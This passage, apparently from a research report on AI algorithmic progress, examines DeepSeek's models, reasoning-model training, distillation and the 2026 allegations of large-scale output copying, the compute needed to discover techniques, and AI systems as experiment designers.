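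DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for more than a year. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the company built V3.1, V3.2 and R1 on it, and that V4, released in April 2026, was its first new architecture since V3. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. That is about 3 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent in V3, which is consistent with the finding that sparser models get more from the same compute.

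In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes V4 as keeping V3's experts and its extra prediction target. The main change is to attention, which now works on compressed versions of the earlier text. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's compute per token and 10 per cent of the memory V3.2 used for its record of earlier tokens. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the compute and 7 per cent of the memory.

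These savings depend on the length of the text, not the size of the training run. A laboratory with few chips would therefore get them in full whenever users gave its model long documents or tasks, and could serve more of those users with the chips it had. Training estimates such as those for MoE leave this benefit out.

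## Reasoning models, copied by method and by output

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before answering. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that solved competition mathematics about as well as o1. A laboratory can build such a model by applying the training method or by training on text written by another company's reasoning model. DeepSeek tried both approaches on the same 32-billion-parameter model, and training on a reasoning model's text worked much better.

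### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, making successful ones more likely and failed ones less likely. To produce a reasoning model, developers use problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares a final number with the known solution or runs code on test cases, so nobody has to write out or mark the reasoning.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied the method to V3 before any chat training. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The software then worked out how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

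advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal.

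The model, R1-Zero, wrote about 5 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only the result and the format. Its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek dealt with these problems in R1 by adding readable examples and further training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, and o1 scored 79.2. On the 2025 competition, which took place after R1's training, R1 scored 75 per cent and o1 scored 80.

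### How rivals caught up with o1

OpenAI had published little about how it trained o1, yet several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, according to Epoch AI, and some used several times less compute. Epoch has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks after the announcement to produce one, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before. The most useful information in the announcement was that the approach worked. Epoch compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did.

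In an earlier case from biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team knew only an outline of the program's design. Its copy scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original, and Epoch estimates that it took roughly half as much compute.

Epoch estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. The tenfold difference is poor evidence about reinforcement learning, because nearly all of R1's advantage came from V3, whose pretraining accounts for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of R1's total.

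The reasoning stage took little compute compared with V3's pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gave an early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 per cent of the pretraining compute. DeepSeek's own figures are lower. Guo and colleagues report 147,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the data produced between them, about 5 per cent of V3's chip hours. At $2 an hour that comes to $294,000, excluding earlier experiments on a smaller model. R1 scored about twice as high on AIME as the ordinary chat version of V3, which scored 39.2 per cent.

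The secret was therefore very valuable to a laboratory that already had a model like V3, and it cost almost nothing to use. A thief inside OpenAI could have stolen it before the announcement, after which it stayed secret for only a few months.

### Whether the method needs a strong model

Weak models rarely produce the correct answers that reinforcement learning depends on. If a model solves a problem on 10 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81 per cent. That chance falls to 15 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent, and to 1.6 per cent at a rate of 0.1 per cent. Most of the compute then goes to answers the model can't learn from.

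Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek first tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter MoE model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, both models tended to repeat themselves. The method began to work on a 32-billion-parameter dense model and two larger MoE models.

But in the same paper, Guo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and it reached 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own chat version. They chose a model from August 2024 so that it couldn't have learned from o1's answers. The threshold therefore seems to depend on whether a model can already solve some of the problems, and both size and the right pretraining text help with that. The threshold isn't high for a rival with a tenth of the leaders' compute, which can download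 an open 32-billion-parameter model instead of training one.

Above the threshold, larger models usually gain more. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, among models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones mostly did better with the same reinforcement learning compute. The benefit of size levelled off near the top of that range. The 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion one at first, because the same compute allowed it more training steps. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found that a large MoE model needed a sixth of the compute to overtake a dense one with 8 billion parameters.

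These comparisons leave out pretraining compute, which was already higher for the larger models. They show that reinforcement learning is more productive in a better model, but they don't give a compute-equivalent gain for training as a whole.

Nobody has measured that gain across a wide range of sizes. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to estimate it by pairing reasoning models with ordinary ones, but the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too few models for a reliable scaling curve. Even for OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model was the starting point. Forethought doubts that a clean experiment would be easy to design. Reinforcement learning comes after a long series of choices about data and training, all of which affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on problems unlike those in training, and researchers have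 no agreed way to measure that benefit.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, finds that the best model size grows as a power of training compute. So a developer with more compute should use a larger model, much as in pretraining. The paper also notes that few such studies exist. The evidence suggests that the gain from this method grows with scale, at an unknown rate, starting from a scale that many laboratories have passed.

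### Recipes that fall behind at larger budgets

Reinforcement learning can also depend on scale in another way, because some versions of it are better in short runs and others in long ones. Khatri and colleagues studied this at Meta and several universities, using more than 400,000 chip hours. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and measured the share of unseen problems that it solved. Loss in pretraining follows a power law, but this share levels off, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

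R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the share solved after C hours of training, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of training that gives half the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two hypothetical recipes both start at 20 per cent, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and reaches half of its improvement after 2,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60 per cent but needs 6,000 hours to reach half of its improvement.

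| Chip hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 58% |

A rival with 10,000 hours would gain nothing from stealing the second recipe, and one with 2,000 hours would do worse by switching to it. A leader with 100,000 hours gets a result from it that the first recipe can't produce with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. Aschenbrenner predicted this situation for methods that a bigger cluster can't replace.

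Khatri and colleagues found such crossings for both batch size and output length, so a laboratory that chose these settings from short tests would have got both wrong. Small batches, in which the model learns from fewer problems at each step, did better early on but then fell behind. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the highest performance it could reach.

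One of the most valuable changes is simple enough to pass on in a sentence. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which disrupts training. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the benefit was much smaller once the other improvements were in place, but the change remained useful in the larger MoE model.

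A laboratory with moderate compute can gain this knowledge without stealing it. Khatri and colleagues tested most changes in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and showed that, in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicts the second half well. R1-Zero took about as many GPU-hours as their longest run, though on older chips, so a company like DeepSeek could run many of the shorter tests. A stolen recipe would mainly save it from repeating those tests.

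Using the recipe to match leading models takes more and more compute, because the amount of reinforcement learning in them has grown fast. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3. The essay *How well does RL scale* estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps a model only about as much as tripling the computation it does when answering. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take about a thousand times more computation when answering or, at the same ratio, a million times more reinforcement learning. These figures are rough, but if R1's reasoning stage took 5 per cent of V3's chip hours, a hundredfold increase in that stage would take five times as many chip hours as V3 did. A laboratory short of chips could train the first reasoning models, but later improvements favour the laboratories with the most chips.

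### The same model trained both ways

Guo and colleagues directly compared the method with distillation. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and another on 800,000 examples from R1's development. Three-quarters of those examples were worked solutions to reasoning problems, with incorrect solutions removed. The team also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models in the same way. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024, the competition problems of MATH-500, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

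| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
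| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, including by 25.6 points on AIME. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters did better on AIME and MATH than the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning.

Training on the examples also took less compute than reinforcement learning. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them two or three times, which takes around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The reinforcement learning run produced over 5 million answers. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took roughly 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about three times as much. The first estimate leaves out the compute used to make R1, which DeepSeek needed but a rival collecting someone else's outputs would not.

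The result is only a partial guide to what a rival could do. DeepSeek used an early recipe, and the later work at Meta found others with higher performance ceilings, so reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model might do better now. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning. (Epoch describes the students as learning from R1's internal probabilities, but Guo and colleagues report ordinary training on text.) *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that many American developers hide their models' full reasoning to prevent copying. A rival without that reasoning would have less to learn from.

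### How much distillation saves

Epoch used the Qwen results to estimate the pretraining compute that distillation saves. On GPQA, the distilled models matched ordinary models pretrained with several times more compute. On MATH, the saving was several orders of magnitude. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test, and Epoch looked for evidence on broader sets of tasks.

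Epoch's clearest example of distillation is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Epoch also considered OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

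Epoch tentatively concludes from these two examples that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks. The evidence is thin. One example measures the saving in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into FLOP.

One limit on distillation is the size of the student. In the table, the smallest model keeps 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 47 per cent on GPQA, where knowledge of science matters more, and 26 per cent on programming. It beats GPT-4o at mathematics but falls well behind it on science. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. But a larger student does not always score higher. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which scored about the same as the 32-billion Qwen on most of these tests.

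A developer can also choose examples that resemble the benchmarks, which makes the model look better at other tasks than it is. Epoch notes that the mini models are often weaker at recalling facts. Anyone who judged a distilled model by its mathematics scores would overestimate how far its developer had caught up.

Leaders can also restrict the supply of outputs to copy by keeping their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. A model that has only imitated worked solutions may struggle with long tasks in unfamiliar settings. For those tasks, developers generally need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on their distilled models but expected it to improve them substantially.

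### The allegations of 2026

By April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported that outsiders were collecting their models' outputs on a large scale to train competing models. Anthropic gave the most detail. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through more than 24,000 accounts, in breach of its terms of service. On 22 April a US House committee unanimously approved a bill against the practice. The next day the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, which described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China.

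The strongest claim came in September from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says the practice significantly shortens their work and lowers their costs. It also says DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to train both V3 and R1.

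Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that V3's pretraining text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They add that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. They say DeepSeek's own models produced the reasoning examples used for R1. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the agencies say about R1, and outsiders don't have the training data that would settle the matter. Others in China have been less defensive. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts".

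Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, accepts that Chinese companies distil American models. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she said that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't reproduce a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up, and warned against assuming that they succeed only by theft. The Meta experiments support her on that point, since Khatri and colleagues' more precise last layer and preferred training formula both came from MiniMax, one of the companies that Anthropic accused.

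The volumes were large enough to matter. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. If three companies split that equally, each would have 12 to 31 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The total is only 1 to 3 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's pretraining, so it could help much more with the later stages of training than with pretraining.

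The volume of distillation doesn't prove that it helps. CNAS argues that capable companies in a fierce market would hardly put so much effort into something that didn't help. That is a fair reason to think distillation works, but if outputs are cheap compared with a training run, even a modest benefit would explain the effort. Measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model with and without the outputs, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if researchers could get the data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in mathematics, science and programming, where distillation should work best, but CNAS concedes that the same pattern would appear if their developers had simply concentrated on those subjects.

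### Why outputs may be worth more than methods

A laboratory that steals a method needs its own compute to use it, whereas one that copies outputs gets the results of compute the leader has already used. R1's solutions drew on V3's pretraining and on millions of attempts at hard problems, most of which a student model does not have to repeat. The leader's chips also generate the text, which leaves the rival's chips free for training.

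Distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning looks largest where compute is scarcest. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME after reinforcement learning, while one of the same size scored 55.5 per cent after distillation. The gap is 33 points, compared with 26 for the 32-billion-parameter models. The two small models came from different generations of Qwen, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, distillation worked at sizes where DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning had failed.

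Outputs also help the follower more than the leader. Leading companies distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests xAI trained the ordinary version of Grok-3 on the outputs of reasoning models. But a company at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from. Distillation can therefore reduce a rival's compute disadvantage, unlike a scale-invariant method, though Epoch doubts it could make up for a tenfold gap.

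Copying a stronger model's outputs also makes the copied method more effective. A model that has learned from a stronger one's solutions succeeds at more problems, so fewer of its groups of 16 answers are all wrong and it learns more from reinforcement learning. By 2026 the basic method was public, but a model good enough to benefit from it was harder for a laboratory with few chips to get.

A method has one advantage over outputs, since its owner can't withdraw it. A laboratory that relies on outputs needs new ones whenever the leader improves, and it can't get them if the leader stops selling access to its best models. It would then have to make further progress through its own reinforcement learning, with the compute it has.

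## What 36 published techniques cost to discover

A laboratory that can't copy a leader's methods has to discover its own, which takes compute as well as ideas. The value of theft therefore depends partly on how much compute discovery takes. If a rival with a tenth of the leaders' compute could discover a technique using little of that compute, stealing it would save little more than time.

### The compute behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

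*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models these built on. For each technique, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. The total for the transformer, for example, includes the versions that the Google team trained with one part changed or removed. Barnett also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was, where the papers gave enough detail.

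Nine of the 36 techniques took a negligible amount of computation to discover. Most of these are ways of spreading a training run over many chips. They don't change the result of the arithmetic, so researchers can check them without training a whole model, but the check requires many chips at once. One such scheme, from 2021, ran on hardware about as fast as 480 H100s. A laboratory with a few dozen chips could not have developed it, but would also have had little use for it.

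Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the techniques with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight H100s. The figures for all 36 total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably have enough chips already.

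The table gives the estimates for some of the techniques covered in earlier sections.

| Technique | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Share of DeepSeek-V3's final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
| Rotary position embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 3% |
| DeepSeek's design for experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 4% |
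| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 12% |

The techniques in the half that took the least compute are mostly older. In the full list, 21 of the 36 took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, but seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. A thief today would want recent techniques, so the compute those took is the better guide. The result for eight H100s is also less reassuring than it seems, because Barnett had no hardware figure for 13 techniques, including nine of the eleven that took the most compute.

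The compute that researchers used per technique grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding the nine techniques that used negligible compute. The speed of their hardware grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so the share of a laboratory's compute needed for the typical technique would have roughly doubled each year if its budget stayed flat.

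If these trends continue to 2028, the median technique will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s to develop. Barnett thinks limits on compute at those levels could slow progress. But at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy its cluster of 2,048 H800s for about 17 days. A company with a cluster that size could develop a few such techniques a year, but couldn't try dozens of ideas at that scale.

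### Cheap to find but most valuable in large runs

A technique that helps most in large training runs can be discovered without one, as the transformer was. The experiments in the original paper used a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing in runs thousands of times larger, and DeepSeek-V3's run used about 80,000 times as much compute as all of those experiments combined.

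A rival with very little compute could therefore have discovered the transformer. Most laboratories in 2017 had enough chips to test the design but hadn't thought of it. Stealing the design would have saved a rival the work of coming up with it, and Barnett's figures don't measure that work.

Barnett counts every technique equally, whether it saves 5 per cent of compute or 99 per cent, and suggests that future work should compare the compute used to discover each technique with its compute-equivalent gain. This would strengthen the historical case that discovery takes little compute, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain up to 2023 to the transformer alone. It would reveal little about techniques that are now secret, since nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much compute they save or how much was needed to find them.

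### Errors in both directions

Published papers leave out most failed ideas and early trials, so Barnett treats the estimates as a lower limit on the compute that researchers used. The catalogue also omits the earlier research that each technique built on, methods used after pretraining, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. The omission of secret techniques matters a lot here, because rivals don't need to steal techniques that have been published.

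Many papers don't test their technique at full scale, and even when researchers ran such a test, the estimates can leave it out. Barnett's figure for the Chinchilla rule, 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, is less than a fifth of the compute DeepMind used to train the Chinchilla model, so it can't include that training run, which confirmed the rule.

But researchers often use more compute than they need. Porian and colleagues, for example, showed with much smaller experiments that the Chinchilla rule could have been found with less. Barnett found that researchers with faster hardware used more compute in total, which suggests that some of the growth in compute used to develop techniques comes from having more chips available. A laboratory short of chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. It might also look for techniques that take less compute to develop and are more useful in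 small models.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Company accounts give a better idea of how much research the published papers leave out. For *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took two Chinese companies' spending on research and development compute from documents that the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the cost of training the models that each company released, assuming that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour and works at a fraction of its top speed. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

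The last two columns of the table show how many experiments each company could run with the rest of its research compute if each experiment used 1 per cent as much compute as a year's final training runs.

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Experiments, at 1% of its own final runs | Experiments, at 1% of OpenAI's final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 940 | 940 |
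| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 710 | 39 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 340 | 23 |

All three companies spent several times as much on other research compute as on final runs. The published experiments behind Barnett's 36 techniques together took less than half as much compute as one final run of V3. Some of the difference arises because the companies also used research compute to generate training text and train models they never released. Their figures also measure spending rather than computation, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Even so, Barnett's catalogue probably leaves out most of the compute that goes into finding a good recipe.

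The last two columns suggest that a small company can test ideas thoroughly at its own scale but not at OpenAI's. MiniMax could not use a technique that helps only at OpenAI's scale until it had far more chips. Being unable to test at that scale is therefore a handicap mainly if MiniMax expects to grow, or if a technique would help at MiniMax's scale but is easier to recognise at a larger one.

### How much a tested recipe could save

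A stolen recipe could help a rival most by reducing these budgets. A leader has to pay for failures as well as successes, and for what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, which are trial runs that prepare for a final one. A thief with the full recipe, including its settings and the list of ideas that failed, could skip much of that work and spend the money on larger training runs. With the same total budget, Z.ai could spend 8.1 times as much on final runs if it skipped all of that work, and MiniMax could spend 4.4 times as much. If each company skipped half, the figures would be 4.6 and 2.7 times.

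This saving differs from a technique's compute-equivalent gain, and a rival could benefit from both. It also favours the follower, because the leader has already run the experiments and has nobody ahead of it to copy.

A rival could not skip all the experiments, though. Barnett's catalogue includes two cases in which DeepSeek tested an idea that other researchers had already published. The experiments in Meta's paper on predicting several tokens at once used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek used another 1.74 × 10²³ on its own version. DeepSeek's tests of a method that teaches models to fill in missing text used about a third more compute than the original paper's experiments. DeepSeek had the full papers but still had to find out whether the ideas worked in its own models. A stolen recipe with exact settings might transfer better than a paper, provided the thief copied the whole design.

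If followers could already learn most of what they need from papers, rumours and rival models, they should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't. Excluding MiniMax's video models, whose training compute is uncertain, lowers its share to about 12 per cent, though that figure understates the true share. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

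Epoch AI takes the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu as a sign that the knowledge leaking from leaders isn't enough to replace a follower's own research. This could be because followers lack details that a thief could supply, in which case theft would save them a lot. Or it could be because they have to repeat most experiments on their own models whatever they know, in which case theft would save them little. DeepSeek's repeated tests support the second explanation, but only for ideas taken from papers.

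### Can small experiments predict large gains?

How far a rival can get without theft also depends on whether small experiments show which techniques will work in large runs. Josephson argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate because they looked unpromising or even harmful in small models. If so, export controls would hold back a rival's research as well as its training runs.

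Tom Davidson, who earlier helped introduce the compute-equivalent gain, argues the opposite in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. As evidence, he points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. If algorithmic progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it has not.

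Josephson agrees this is a fair point but replies that "small" now means something different at a leading laboratory. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. He thinks such mid-scale experiments, guided by theory and researchers' judgement, probably show which techniques will prove useful. If so, laboratories with a lot of compute keep their advantage because they can run more of these experiments.

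Josephson and Davidson disagree less than they first seem to, since neither thinks a laboratory has to test every idea in a full-sized run. Barnett's estimate for the transformer counts against Josephson's account of the past, because eight chips were enough to discover the most important advance. But Davidson's evidence from the steady pace of progress is weaker than it looks. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer in ever larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, progress could have continued even while new discoveries became rarer.

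For a company like DeepSeek, hundreds of chips for experiments are within reach, so even Josephson's version of the argument leaves it able to find many techniques. It would work more slowly than a leader. Davidson discusses a formula that economists use for production with two inputs, which gives a rough idea of how much more slowly:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is the work of researchers. Davidson sets α, the weight given to compute, at 0.5. ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. The more negative ρ is, the more a shortage of either input slows progress. Estimates from other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, while Davidson expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research.

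A rival with researchers as good as the leader's (L = 1) but a tenth of the compute (K = 0.1) would progress at 17 per cent of the leader's pace if ρ is −1.2, at 28 per cent if ρ is −0.2, and at 32 per cent as ρ approaches 0. It would therefore need three to six years to discover what the leader discovers in one. Economists developed the formula for other industries, and Davidson warns against relying on it for AI research, especially when the inputs change by very large amounts. But for a tenfold difference in compute, the disagreement about ρ changes the rival's estimated pace by less than a factor of two.

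Davidson also notes that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. A method that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at that level, so stealing such a method would also speed up a rival's own research.

### Why growing compute exposes secrets

As Forethought argues, a scale-dependent technique also becomes easier to find as a rival's own experiments grow. In a small experiment, a twofold tuning error like the one Wen and colleagues found for AdamW could hide a technique's twofold gain. The same error could not hide the technique in a run large enough for its gain to reach a hundredfold.

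Forethought pictures techniques as a series of pools, each of which opens when training runs become large enough for its techniques to matter. Researchers explore a pool more thoroughly as more of them get enough compute to reach it. A discovery can also be worth more if it comes later, since a method that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain in the larger runs a few years from now.

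This limits how long secrecy can protect a leader from a rival whose compute is growing. Stealing a technique would save that rival the years it would have taken to notice the technique itself. A rival whose compute stayed fixed might never notice it, but would also benefit much less from stealing it. Secrecy would work best for techniques with small, steady gains, because these don't become obvious at any scale.

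The argument seems to conflict with Barnett's catalogue, where the compute used to discover a technique rises over time. Both could be true if researchers have already found most of the techniques that show up in small experiments and now have to look in larger ones. A growing rival would then find the leader's older secrets fairly easily but would still be unable to find the newest ones.

### AI systems as researchers

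AI systems can now design experiments, which changes how much a laboratory learns from scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently they do this on eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training text and training small language models. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding system, the same for every model, ran it on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time, which is at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a few times the compute used to develop the transformer.

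Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to direct the same coding system, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

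A rival short of chips could benefit from this more than a company with plenty of them, as long as it could buy access to the best models. Without that access, it would fall further behind. The best Chinese model in the test, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, had a multiplier of 0.59, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 0.45. Opus 5.5 was 3.9 times as efficient as GLM 5.3, which is about six months of progress at the recent rate of improvement. The margins of error for single models are wide, and the gap in final scores was much smaller, with Opus 5.5 at 1.14 times the expert's result and GLM 5.3 at 0.89 times.

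Leaders have other advantages too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated multiplier rose by 38 per cent, though this could be due to chance, and its total cost rose by 53 per cent. A company with more chips can run more of this thinking. Epoch AI expects leaders to be able to run more of the best systems on their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same.

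The test is much simpler than research at a leading laboratory. It measures how much sooner one chip produces a given result, so it doesn't show that a laboratory could replace many chips working in parallel. Each task also had a clear score that the models could check as they worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. *rTaste* (2026), which had AI agents propose small experiments and forecast the results, reports that the agents are weaker at judging their own proposals. It also cites an assessment of four leading laboratories that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

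For now, AI systems that do research reduce the value of stealing some techniques more than others. Most of the stronger solutions in *TasteVal* combined or adapted published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions and about 1,600 further experiments and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one. A rival could use such systems to find better settings or a better data filter instead of stealing them, but there is not yet evidence that the systems could produce an idea as new as the transformer was in 2017.

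## Developer efficiency across 809 language models

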